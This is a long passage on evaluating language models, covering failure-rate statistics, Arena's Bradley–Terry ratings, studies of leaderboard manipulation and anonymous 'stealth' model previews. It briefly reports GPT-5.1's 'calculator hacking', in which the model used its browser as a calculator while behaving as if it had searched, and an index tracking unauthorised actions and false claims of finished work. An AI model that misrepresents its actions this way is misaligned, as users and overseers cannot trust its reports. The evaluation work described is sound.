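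No affordable suite is large enough to catch the rarest failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers test on hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send released models billions a day. The paper uses a more general form of the same formula. Because some prompts are more likely to cause a failure than others, each gets its own probability p₁, p₂ and so on, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). A prompt that hasn't yet caused a failure may still have a small probability of causing one, and the developer can estimate it, for instance by running the prompt many times. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities in a small test, measure how fast they rise as the number of prompts grows, and extend that trend to predict how likely the worst prompts in a much larger set are to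 cause a failure.

This lets a developer get more out of the prompts it has, but it can't make up for missing kinds of prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that such forecasts will tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacks. The same limit applies to OpenAI's simulated conversations. Williams and colleagues say that a disaster that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the formula gives a chance of about 10 percent), and that old conversations may never trigger a failure that comes from a new ability. They recommend other methods for such risks.

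### Recognising a failure and scoring it

A test reveals a failure only if the person or program checking the answers recognises it. If the checker recognises only half of the failures, a failure rate of 5 percent is as hard to detect as one of 2.5 percent, and the chance of catching at least one failure in 60 prompts drops from 95 to 78 percent. If the checker recognises one in ten, the chance is 26 percent.

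Voters often miss errors. Jung and colleagues selected mathematical questions with a definite answer and had two language models check the responses, keeping the 2,143 battles where both checkers agreed. In 23 percent of these, only one response was right, and voters chose it 74 percent of the time. When both responses were right, voters still named a winner in 56 percent of battles, apparently based on the style of the explanation. A model that makes arithmetic errors could therefore do well in such a vote if its explanations are appealing.

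Some failures don't show in the answer. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched, which Williams and colleagues call "calculator hacking". The calculation might be correct, giving the user no reason to object, so finding the problem requires checking what the model did as well as what it wrote. In a retrospective test, OpenAI's automated audit of simulated conversations detected the behavior, and Williams and colleagues conclude that the audit would have found it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single failure, and a fairly common one.

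A later release showed that the tools in the test matter as well. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted calculator hacking in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test system and the real one. At the true rate, testers would need about 8,500 conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once, compared with about 176,000 at the predicted rate. The harness (the software around a model in a test, including its tools) should therefore match what users will get as closely as possible.

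For each task type, the developer should write the scoring rule before it sees any answers. Otherwise it's tempting to decide, after a bad result, that a certain kind of mistake doesn't count. Williams and colleagues fixed the instructions for their automatic graders in advance and used the same ones before and after release, so that a change in the score would reflect a change in the model's behaviour.

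The method of judging should suit the type of task. Mathematics answers should be checked against an answer key, and code should be tested by running it. A vote by readers is reasonable for judging the tone of a letter. Voting is less suitable for questions about political disputes, because it records which side the voters favour. Jung and colleagues found 81 comparisons with a clear winner in which one answer took a side and the other set out several views. The one-sided answer won 54 percent of them, which is too close to half to show a preference. A developer that wants its model to present several views would do better to have trained readers check for that than to count votes.

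Long tasks should give partial credit, which shows where a model fails. Khanal and colleagues split each task into three to six parts with fixed weights. In one task, fixing a program that queried its database too often, a model could earn 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1 percent of its short tasks and 25 percent of its longest ones without finishing even the first part. Its developer would want to look at how the model starts long tasks before working on how it finishes them.

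### Reporting each type separately

The report should give each task type its own line, with the number of prompts, the score and a margin of error. The margins will differ, since *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that the category of prompt affects both a model's rank and how certain that rank is. With 20 types and the usual 95 percent margins, a model exactly as good as its rival will look clearly better or worse on about one of them by chance. If the model looks weak on one type, the developer can run fresh prompts of that type before spending weeks on a repair.

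Readers usually want an overall score too. If the developer gives one, it should publish the weights so that readers who do a different mix of work can recalculate it. Jung and colleagues built a web page that lets users choose categories, set their weights and watch the ranking change. The weights matter because models' rankings often differ between categories. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared models on questions sorted by subject and found that 29.5 percent of all pairs of models swapped order between the science questions and the art and sports questions.

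How the scores for different task types are combined also matters. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a dishonest developer would have to train its model on to reach first place in a suite of 24 tasks and 4,507 models. The typical model needed 13 when the leaderboard used a plain average, and 22 when it used the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. With a plain average, very high scores on half the tasks can make up for poor scores on the rest, so an honest developer can also overlook a weakness. Counting rivals beaten limits this but ignores margins, so a loss by one point looks the same as a loss by 50 if no other model lies in between. A developer looking for faults can avoid both problems by reporting the lowest task-type score alongside the total.

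### Who is missing from volunteer traffic

People choose to use public comparison sites, and many are curious about AI. Besides the large share of programming prompts, Jung and colleagues found over 1,000 that were only greetings, such as "hi there". Voters named a winner in 79 percent of those battles, though the answers were often almost equally good. The site itself may influence what people ask. Arena's start page suggests six tasks, all of them things to build, such as a landing page, a browser game or an online shop.

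The French government runs a similar site for conversations in French. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper about the site, reports that its users tend to be people already interested in AI or digital tools, and that their preferences may not match those of people with fewer digital skills. The paper adds that visitors may type short prompts to test the models instead of bringing work they need to do. Such traffic will include few long documents or jobs that take an afternoon, even if the visitors come from all backgrounds.

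Recruiting people can correct some of this. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 models in pairs without seeing the models' names. They recruited set numbers by age, ethnic group and political leaning, asked for at least three exchanges in each conversation, and adjusted the results to match the census. Age made the most difference, with a model's rank in an age group differing from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

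A site with few older visitors would therefore have made Magistral look better than it would to the public as a whole. Petrova and colleagues work for Prolific, the company that supplied the participants, so they have an interest in showing that recruited samples are needed, but they have published the data for others to check. Their participants took part for pay and chose their own topics, so the study controls the mix of people more than the mix of questions.

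The designers of a test suite choose its tasks, so they can include 60 tax calculations, 60 contracts and 60 translations into Swahili whether or not anyone who needs them visits a voting site. They can also provide answer keys for work that voters judge badly, and include tasks that would take a visitor all day. But the suite covers only what its designers thought of, and it becomes less useful if models train on its questions, so some testers keep the questions private.

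Volunteer prompts are still useful for finding problems that the test writers overlooked. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free use of ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in return for sharing what they wrote. Their predictions of how often a model would misbehave were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent records. Part of that difference must come from the age of the conversations rather than volunteer bias. Even so, the old volunteer prompts gave a rough idea of which problems would be common.

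When a visitor's prompt exposes a fault in a kind of work the suite doesn't cover, the developer can add that kind of work as a new task type and write 60 prompts for it. The developer then has a good chance of seeing the fault again if it affects at least one in 20 prompts of that type.

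## Turning blind votes into a rating

Arena computes its ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. A developer that gets a rating in private has to judge how much of a lead could come from luck, formatting or tampering, and the formula helps with all three.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The method gives each AI model a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the chance that a voter prefers A's answer is

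P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

where e is about 2.718. Dividing the top and bottom by e^a gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))), so only the difference between the two strengths matters. Adding the same amount to every strength changes none of the predictions. The operator therefore has to fix the scale somewhere, for example by setting one model's strength to zero.

Arena converts the strengths to a more convenient scale by multiplying them by 400 / ln 10, or about 173.7, and adding a constant. Chess players know this scale from their Elo ratings. If A leads B by d points, then

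P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. For a lead of 20 points, 10^(20/400) is 1.122, so the odds are 1.122 to 1 and the higher-rated model should win 1.122 / 2.122 = 52.9 percent of battles.

| Lead in points | Battles the leader should win |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

To find the strengths, a program searches for the set of numbers that makes the recorded votes most probable. It uses all the votes at once and gives old and new ones equal weight. Elo ratings in chess change after every game, so recent games count for more. That suits chess players, who improve and decline, better than it suits a model whose weights stay the same. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a score updated after each vote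 never settles on a model's true strength, while a fit to all the votes does, if a true strength exists.

There may be no set of scores that fits all the results. Suppose X wins 60 percent of its battles with Y, and Y wins 60 percent of its battles with Z. Each result means odds of 1.5 to 1, so the formula has to predict odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1 for X against Z, a win rate of 69 percent. But if Z is good at the work X does badly, X might win only half of those battles, and no three scores would fit all the results. The program then computes compromise scores, which hide X's weakness just as an average over task types would.

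### How many votes a rating needs

The uncertainty is easiest to work out when an unreleased model meets one equally good opponent, whose rating the operator already knows, and nobody votes for a tie. After n votes, the model's share of wins has a standard error of 0.5 / √n. The 95 percent margin is 1.96 times that, which for 1,000 votes is 3.1 percentage points either way. Near an even match, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the margin is about ±22 points. For any number of votes,

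margin in points ≈ 681 / √n

A margin of ±5 points therefore needs (681 / 5)², or about 18,500 votes.

| Votes | 95% margin in points |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±22 |
| 5,000 | ±10 |
| 10,000 | ±7 |
| 18,500 | ±5 |
| 100,000 | ±2 |

Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes gives only a rough rating. A model that scores 20 points above a released rival after 1,000 votes could easily be no better.

Choosing between two variants is harder still, because both ratings contain errors. With 1,000 votes each, the margin of error on the difference between them is about ±30 points. Reducing it to ±5 would take about 37,000 votes per variant, or 74,000 in all. Direct battles between the variants would require only 18,500 votes, but Arena does not allow battles between two unreleased models.

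LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post releasing the code that computes the ratings, gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124, with a 95 percent interval from about 1,118 to 1,131. In the simple case above, a margin that narrow would take about 11,000 votes. The interval accounts only for chance in which votes came in, not for changes in who visits the site or what they ask.

### Many opponents, ties and uneven sampling

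On the real site, a model meets dozens of opponents, some much weaker or stronger than itself. Votes in one-sided battles carry less information because the result is more predictable. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.083 for a gap of 400 points, so about three votes at that gap carry as much information as one vote in an even match.

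Drawing votes from a wider range of opponents usually makes a rating only slightly less precise. If all of a model's 1,000 votes come from even matches, the margin of error is ±22 points. If half come instead from battles with opponents 200 points weaker, it grows to ±23. Uncertainty about the opponents' ratings widens it a little more. In return, the rating depends less on how the model compares with any single rival.

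A common way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for both models. Suppose A wins 42 percent of its battles with B, loses 28 percent and ties 30 percent. Counting ties as half-wins gives A a score of 57 percent and a lead of 49 rating points. Dropping the ties leaves A with 60 percent of the remaining battles and a lead of 70 points. Half-wins also narrow the margin of error, but they shrink the lead in about the same proportion, so A's lead is no easier to distinguish from chance. With either method, the rating doesn't show whether voters chose a tie because both answers were good or because both were bad.

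Arena also doesn't show every pair equally often. Under the policy of September 2025, LMArena showed a released model more often if its rating was high or still uncertain. Arena now gives released models roughly equal chances, with extra battles for new and leading ones. Because voters don't behave exactly as the formula assumes, a model's rating depends slightly on which opponents it was paired with. If they did, uneven sampling would affect only the margins of error.

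Arena reweights the votes, which it claims keeps the ratings unbiased however it chooses the pairs. The usual method is to divide each vote's weight by the probability that its pair is shown. If one pair is shown four times as often as another, each vote on it counts a quarter as much. This corrects for the choice of opponents but not for the prompts, which visitors choose. Votes on rarely shown pairs also count for more, so a few odd ones can distort the ratings more.

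### Correcting for length and formatting

Voters may prefer an answer because it is longer or more neatly laid out. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024) began to correct for this by adding four features of the answers to the formula: length, headings, bold text and lists. The corrected version is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃ + c₄x₄)))

Each x is the difference between A's and B's answers in one of these features, and each c measures how strongly that feature sways voters. The program estimates the c values along with the models' strengths, so length gets its own estimated value, as each model does.

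For example, suppose A has an uncorrected lead of 49 points over B and usually writes longer answers. If votes across the whole site show that this much extra length adds 35 points, A's corrected lead is 14. The program can separate the effect of length from the rest of A's lead because answer lengths vary, so in some battles A writes the shorter answer.

According to LMArena, the ranking changed once the formula included length and formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues noted that recent models on the site seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, and extended the method to correct for sentiment. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, runs a competing voting platform called Showdown. The company's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a correction for loading time as well as for length and formatting.

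The correction can remove too much, because length isn't purely a matter of style. A longer explanation may include a step that the shorter one left out. The program detects only that longer answers tend to win, so it may treat some of the benefit of a complete answer as a preference for length. A developer should look at both ratings. If the corrected rating is much lower, the model tends to win with long or heavily formatted answers, and someone has to read a sample of them to see whether the extra text was useful.

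The effect of style also depends on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena noticed in August 2025 that style influenced votes differently when models searched the web, and it made the uncorrected rating the default for its web search leaderboard.

Arena used the same technique when it changed how it collects votes. Since March 2026 it has turned 10 percent of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and in May it began counting the votes from those battles. These votes had two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula, though such terms can only correct biases that someone has already noticed.

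### Predicting votes before they arrive

In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which estimates a model's rating before people have voted on it. According to Arena's *AutoEval scores*, AutoEval uses a reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer. Arena trained the reward model on millions of past votes to give higher scores to the answers people had preferred.

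AutoEval rates a new model by having it answer real prompts from the site that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers. A formula of the same form as Bradley–Terry's then turns the two scores into a fractional vote, such as 0.7 for one answer and 0.3 for the other. Arena combines these artificial votes with the human votes on other models and computes the rating as usual. This takes less than an hour, compared with days for live voting. Arena labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

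Arena tested the method by training a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and using it to predict ratings for models released later. Arena reports a correlation above 0.98 between the predicted and live rankings. Although Arena was evaluating its own product, the test design was sensible because the reward model was trained without any votes on the models it had to rate.

A correlation that high is possible even when one model is badly misplaced. If AutoEval put 40 models in perfect order except for one that it placed 14 positions too high, the Spearman correlation, a common measure of how well two rankings agree, would still be just above 0.98. Arena's other results make a large mistake less likely in this test. AutoEval picked the better model in over 90 percent of pairs whose true ratings were more than 10 points apart, and in every pair more than 15 points apart. That is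 probably accurate enough for deciding which of several variants to test live.

It is more doubtful that AutoEval could detect a new kind of failure. Suppose a new model invents quotations from documents that visitors have pasted in, which earlier models rarely did. Visitors who know the document would vote against those answers. But the reward model was trained on few votes lost for that reason, and a fluent answer with a false quotation looks much like the answers that used to win. It would be likely to catch the failure only if the faulty answers resembled ones that voters had disliked before. If visitors don't notice the false quotations, the live votes won't reveal the problem either.

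Arena acknowledges part of this difficulty. It says people's preferences change over time and the faults of better models are harder to see, so it has to keep training the reward model on recent votes. But those votes exist only after people have used the new models. A test of average rank is also poor at detecting rare faults. A fault that turns one battle in 100 from a win into a loss lowers the rating by about 7 points, which is less than the margin of error after 5,000 live votes.

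The most useful warning may come when live votes replace the prediction. If a model's live rating is well below its AutoEval score, voters have found something the reward model did not detect, and the developer can look for prompts on which it and the voters disagree.

Arena now measures some failures without relying on which answer people prefer. On 8 October 2026 it added an Alignment Index, which tracks problems such as unauthorised actions and misleading claims to have finished a job in sessions where models carry out multi-step work. Four days later it replaced another of these measures, which tracks how well models recover from command-line errors, because the old version had missed some real errors and gave no credit to models that made none.

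### How a few votes can decide first place

A vote affects a model's estimated strength more when the result is more surprising. If a model has a 95 percent chance of beating a weak opponent, a win pulls the estimate up in proportion to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and a loss pulls it down in proportion to 0.95. One such loss therefore cancels out 19 wins.

Huang and colleagues at MIT and IBM Research showed how much this can matter in a public set of 57,477 Arena votes. Removing two votes moved one version of GPT-4 out of first place and another into it, as The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reported. In those two votes, the original leader had lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. The researchers also had a strong AI model judge the same answers, and it found both votes atypical.

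Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi extended this work to other changes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (May 2026). They estimated how much each vote affected the ranking, changed the most influential votes, and recomputed the ratings. In the same collection of votes, reversing three or removing five was enough to change the leader. Huang and colleagues had changed the leader by removing fewer votes, probably because the two teams chose the votes differently.

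These results are less alarming than they sound. If a model has 4,000 votes from even matches, turning one of its losses into a win raises its rating by 0.17 points. Three such changes raise it by about half a point, while the margin of error on its rating is ±11 points. Three votes can decide first place only if the leaders are almost exactly level, and then the margins already show that nobody knows which is better. A company that advertises first place on such a lead is still misleading people.

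Oyarhoseini and colleagues also used a stricter test, in which the lower-ranked model had to overtake the higher-ranked one by enough that their 95 percent intervals no longer overlapped. On average, this took 13 times as many changes. At one place in the Arena ranking, it took 12 reversed votes instead of one, which is still very few. They calculated the intervals with an approximation that omits some sources of error, so the true intervals may be wider and harder to separate.

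The overall order was much more stable than first place. After Oyarhoseini and colleagues reversed the 30 votes that would do the most damage, only about 15 of the 2,016 possible pairs of models swapped places. Reversing 30 votes at random hardly changed anything.

Removing a whole model had a larger effect. Deleting the most influential model, along with its 6 percent of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 other models, one of them by 10 places. An operator that discards the votes on a retired model can therefore reorder unrelated models.

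The same calculations can help an honest operator. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used them to choose which models to compare next, and on average this narrowed a chosen model's interval more than a method like Arena's did. They suggest an operator could also delay an update or collect more votes when a few battles influence the result too much.

### Why votes on other models matter

People can raise a model's rank without voting on it. Suppose three models, A, B and C, are compared in 100 battles per pair. B beats A 51 to 49, and both beat C 70 to 30.

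| Model | Wins at first | Wins after five votes change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 119 | 119 |
| B | 121 | 116 |
| C | 60 | 65 |

B is first. If five voters who preferred B to C switch to C, B drops to 116 wins and A moves into first place, even though no votes involving A have changed and B still beats A by 51 to 49. When all pairs meet equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models in order of total wins, so A's rating would also overtake B's.

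Election theorists know this problem from the Borda count, in which each voter ranks all the candidates. With n candidates, a voter's top choice gets n − 1 points, the next gets n − 2, and so on down to zero. Gordienko and colleagues note that ranking candidates by these points gives the same order as ranking them by the average share of rivals they beat. A candidate's supporters can therefore help it by ranking its closest rival below candidates they like less.

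In *Leaderboard Hacking* (November 2026), Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues reasoned from earlier work linking Bradley–Terry ratings to the Borda count that manipulations known from elections should also work on leaderboards. They tested this by simulating three such manipulations on about 100,000 public Arena votes covering 55 models. In the voting and prompting simulations, they added votes equal to at most 10 percent of the total.

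| Manipulation | What changes | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic voting | People vote against their real preference, including on other models | 15 to 20 places |
| Strategic nomination | Someone enters extra models that the favoured model beats more easily than its rivals do | 15 places |
| Strategic prompting | People vote honestly but choose prompts that suit the favoured model | 15 places |
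| Nomination and prompting together | Both the competitors and the prompts | 45 places |

Recalculating the ratings for each possible vote made strategic voting more effective than a quicker rule did. With this slower method, 23 of the 55 models rose by more than 10 places. A rise of two or three places usually took less than 2 percent of the votes.

Extra models can also distort a ranking when nobody intends it. Suppose a fourth model joins the example above, and A beats it 60 times in 100 while B beats it 50 times, so A gains 10 wins on B. Leaderboards often list a family of similar models from one company, so Fleisig and colleagues checked how the real ranking changed when they left out whole families. A family's presence moved some other models by up to four places. Claude 3 Sonnet ranked two places higher because the other Claude models were included.

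Strategic prompting is the hardest to call cheating, because every vote can be sincere. In the simulation, extra votes on prompts in Hungarian raised Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and extra votes on prompts in Croatian raised Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Splitting prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics, instead of by language, raised models by up to 14 places.

These figures probably overstate what new prompts would achieve. For each model, Fleisig and colleagues chose the language in which it had ranked highest, sometimes from as few as 20 battles, and added copies of those battles. If a model had won in Scots by luck, those lucky wins would be copied thousands of times. Their analysis fits this explanation, since models gained more when their best language had fewer battles.

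The combined figure of 45 places is also an extreme case, since only nine models rose by more than 10 places in that simulation. Models were generally easier to move up when many others had slightly higher ratings, because a small gain in points then moved them past several rivals. This is another reason to report ratings with margins and give less attention to rank.

Fleisig and colleagues did not observe anyone doing these things, and for ethical reasons they did not try them on a live leaderboard. Their main results for strategic voting assume that the manipulator knows which models are in a battle, and wrong guesses on a blind site would weaken the effect. They found that the number of votes a manipulator needs grows roughly in proportion to the total number of votes. Arena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so 2 percent would be more than 100,000. Its coding and search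 leaderboards are closer in size to the data they used, and easier to influence.

An unreleased model has few votes, so its rating is especially easy to move. If it has won 500 of 1,000 battles against equally rated models, 50 extra votes in its favor raise its rating by about 17 points. If the developer's own staff cast those votes, they would also make the developer's evidence about its model less reliable. The increase would add to any inflation from testing many variants and publishing only the best.

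### Defences against manipulation

Operators can make dishonest voting harder without changing the formula. Fleisig and colleagues suggest requiring voters to log in, blocking automated accounts, and looking for people whose votes almost always help the same model, since sincere votes on many pairs should sometimes hurt it. They also suggest stopping people from viewing many battles and voting on only a few. Since September 2025 Arena has removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also filters out battles in which a model reveals its identity. A group that spreads its votes over many accounts, or manipulates only some of those votes, would be much harder to detect.

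An operator can counter strategic nomination by limiting how many similar models one company submits. Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the formula based on the Dowdall system, a version of the Borda count that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Nauru uses the Dowdall system for elections, and research there suggests that strategic voting works less well than in Kiribati, which has used the ordinary Borda count.

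In their version, a win by the model ranked r counts for

(1 − β) + β / r

where β is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator chooses. If β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. If it is 0.75, a win by the top model counts for 1 and a win by the 43rd for about 0.27, so an upset by a weak model does much less damage. The table shows what happened to strategic nomination. The last column uses Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

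| β | Average gain in places | Largest gain | Agreement with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain almost in half. But the average gain rises slightly, so this value does little to prevent small manipulations. It also changes the ranking when nobody has cheated, swapping the order of about 3 percent of model pairs. An operator would have to justify that to the companies whose models lose places.

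To counter strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues propose grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. A flood of Hungarian prompts would then not increase Hungarian's weight in the overall rating. But equal weights would give the few people who write in a rare language a lot of influence, and a manipulator could target a small group instead. To limit this, the operator would need to require a minimum number of votes per group or weight each language by how much people use it. Fleisig and colleagues also outline a formula in which repeated votes on similar prompts and answers count for progressively less, but they have not tested it.

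## Running an anonymous preview among developers

A stealth model gets no votes or rating, so its developer has to find its faults in the logs of how people used it and in whatever they choose to write about it.

### How a preview works

OpenRouter ran its first preview, Quasar Alpha, in April 2025, after OpenAI offered it an unreleased model for a two-week trial. According to *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025), a post by the coding-software company Roo Code, the OpenRouter team had about 24 hours between approval and launch, which it spent removing clues to the model's origin. OpenAI's error messages look different from Anthropic's, and an answer ID that starts with "chatcmpl-" identifies the model as OpenAI's, so the team disguised the errors and changed the IDs. It couldn't hide how the model split text into tokens or called outside tools, and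 people on Twitter soon recognised both. The team had expected this and only wanted to avoid leaking the name.

The code name came out of a brainstorming session, allegedly with help from GPT-4.5. Three months later, OpenRouter went further and attributed a model called Cypher Alpha to "Cypher Labs", a provider that its *New Stealth Model* (2025) described as fictional.

Access is free, but under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), the current terms for all stealth models, users provide their "user content" in exchange, meaning their prompts and the model's answers. The provider, the company running the model, receives this content with a scrambled user ID, so it should be able to tell that 50 requests came from one person without learning who that person is.

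Programmers don't need new software to take part. OpenRouter accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI, so someone whose coding tool already connects to OpenRouter usually has to change only the model's name. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha*, the listing for the unreleased model of that name, ranks tools by how much traffic they sent the model. At one point Claude Code was third, so people were running it inside a product made by Anthropic, a rival of the model's developer.

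Coding tools also make the records more informative. They typically read files, edit them, run the project's tests and send the results back to the model. A provider that keeps the whole exchange can often see whether the code worked, even if the programmer never comments on it. OpenRouter also opened a discussion thread on the chat service Discord for both Quasar Alpha and Cypher Alpha to collect complaints in users' own words. Users can explain there why a fault annoyed them, and the provider can check the logs to see how often it happened.

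OpenRouter may remove a stealth model at any time, at the provider's request or on its own initiative, without telling users first. If the developer then releases the model, it gets an ordinary listing under its real name. GeekPark found that the old pages for Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha now carry a note of what each model became.

### From Quasar Alpha to Hunter Alpha

Hugging Face's *GLM-5*, an article on a site where developers share models, identifies Quasar Alpha as GPT-4.1 and a later stealth model, Sherlock Alpha, as xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Pony Alpha, the early version of Zhipu's GLM-5, followed in February 2026. Some users guessed its maker because its answers resembled those of Zhipu's other GLM models and because the Year of the Horse was about to begin. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, confirmed the guess after five days.

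Hunter Alpha stayed anonymous for longer. It appeared on 11 March 2026, and a week later no company had claimed it, according to an agency report on TechCentral, a South African technology news site. When Reuters questioned the model, it described itself as a Chinese AI and gave May 2025 as the end of its training data, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Daniel Dewhurst, an engineer, thought its reasoning style was probably the strongest sign of a link to DeepSeek. Umur Ozkul, who runs independent tests, compared its token handling with that of DeepSeek's existing systems and concluded that it was probably not DeepSeek's next model.

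The model was Xiaomi's, so Ozkul was right. Token handling was better evidence here than reasoning style, because a model can pick up the reasoning style of another company's model if it trains on similar text.

### Ox Alpha, 20 to 26 August 2026

Ox Alpha became available on OpenRouter and OpenCode on 20 August. It accepted text, images and video, but not audio. OpenCode promised almost unlimited free use for a week, until about 27 August, which was three days longer than OpenRouter's offer.

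People immediately began trying to identify Ox Alpha's developer. A programmer known as unclecode built modelprint, a tool that sends nine technical probes to an unnamed model and compares its replies with those of known models. Some probes count tokens, because companies split text differently. The same passage might come to 212 tokens in one company's system and 230 in another's. SiliconANGLE reported that Ox Alpha matched Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released six days earlier, on six probes, including all four that count tokens. No other company's best candidate matched more than two of the four token counts. The programmer warned that a match showed shared infrastructure, not that the models were the same, because a company can run two different models on the same system.

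Other testers disagreed. Some suggested Xiaomi, and a competing analysis of how Ox Alpha split text pointed to Microsoft's MAI models, according to Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*. Someone also sent the model a deliberately faulty request and received an error message containing details of its internal systems that pointed to Z.ai, the Cypriot newspaper Politis reported in *Το μυστήριο του Ox Alpha*. OpenRouter had disguised similar errors for OpenAI 16 months earlier.

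Z.ai said on 26 August that it had made the model. It released the weights the same day under the name GLM-5.3-Flash, according to SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026). The model has 320 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights, and uses 18 billion of them at a time.

### Eight tasks out of ten

The first score that drew attention came from Ben Davis, a programmer who ran Ox Alpha on ten tasks from DeepSWE, a test of long software jobs by the company Datacurve. DeepSWE has 113 tasks drawn from 91 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. GeekPark reported that Ox Alpha passed about eight of the ten, but Davis warned that the result from such a small sample could be far off.

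The usual margin of error doesn't work well here, because it would run from 55 to 105 percent. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, avoids impossible values. If a model passes a share p of n tasks, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For eight passes in ten tasks, the 95 percent Wilson interval for the pass rate is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, or 49 to 94 percent. A model that passes half of all such tasks could plausibly get this result, and so could one that passes nine in ten.

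A larger retest later put Ox Alpha at about 63 percent, well inside that interval. A model with a true success rate of 63 percent would pass eight or more of ten randomly chosen tasks about 22 percent of the time. If five people each tried a different ten tasks, the chance that at least one of them would see eight or more passes is 71 percent, and that result is the one that would spread. The fall from 80 to 63 percent could therefore happen without a fault in either test.

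SiliconANGLE reports that Davis later ran the full DeepSWE set, which would make 113 tasks, and that Ox Alpha came out roughly level with GPT-5.6 Sol at its "mid" setting. It gives no percentage, while GeekPark gives the 63 percent but not the number of tasks. The two reports probably describe the same run, and the table assumes that they do and that the model tried each task once. The table also includes a separate run, reported in Hugging Face's *Ox Alpha*, on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work done through typed computer commands.

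| Test | Tasks passed | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, first run | About 8 of 10 | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| DeepSWE, full set | About 71 of 113 | 63% | 54% to 71% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 18 of 72 | 25% | 16% to 36% |

The Terminal-Bench score is much lower because the tasks are different, so it doesn't contradict the other two. Even the full DeepSWE set has a margin of error of about nine points either way. Reducing that to five points would take roughly 360 tasks, more than three times as many as the test has.

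Davis's first comparison also put Claude Fable 5 at 65 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol at 52 percent, on what SiliconANGLE describes as the same tasks. If each model had tried ten tasks once and either passed or failed, every score would be a multiple of ten. The two scores would fit if each rival had four tries at each task, since 26 successes in 40 attempts is 65 percent and 21 is 52.5 percent.

The public DeepSWE leaderboard also gives every model four tries, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* notes that the results for individual tasks are public. Davis could therefore have looked up the rivals' results on his ten tasks instead of running those models himself. The test's instructions, on the software site Harbor, include a command that picks a fixed random set of ten. If he looked up the results, the rivals may have been tested under different conditions from Ox Alpha. The leaderboard runs every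 model in the same harness, and a different harness or reasoning setting could have raised or lowered Ox Alpha's score.

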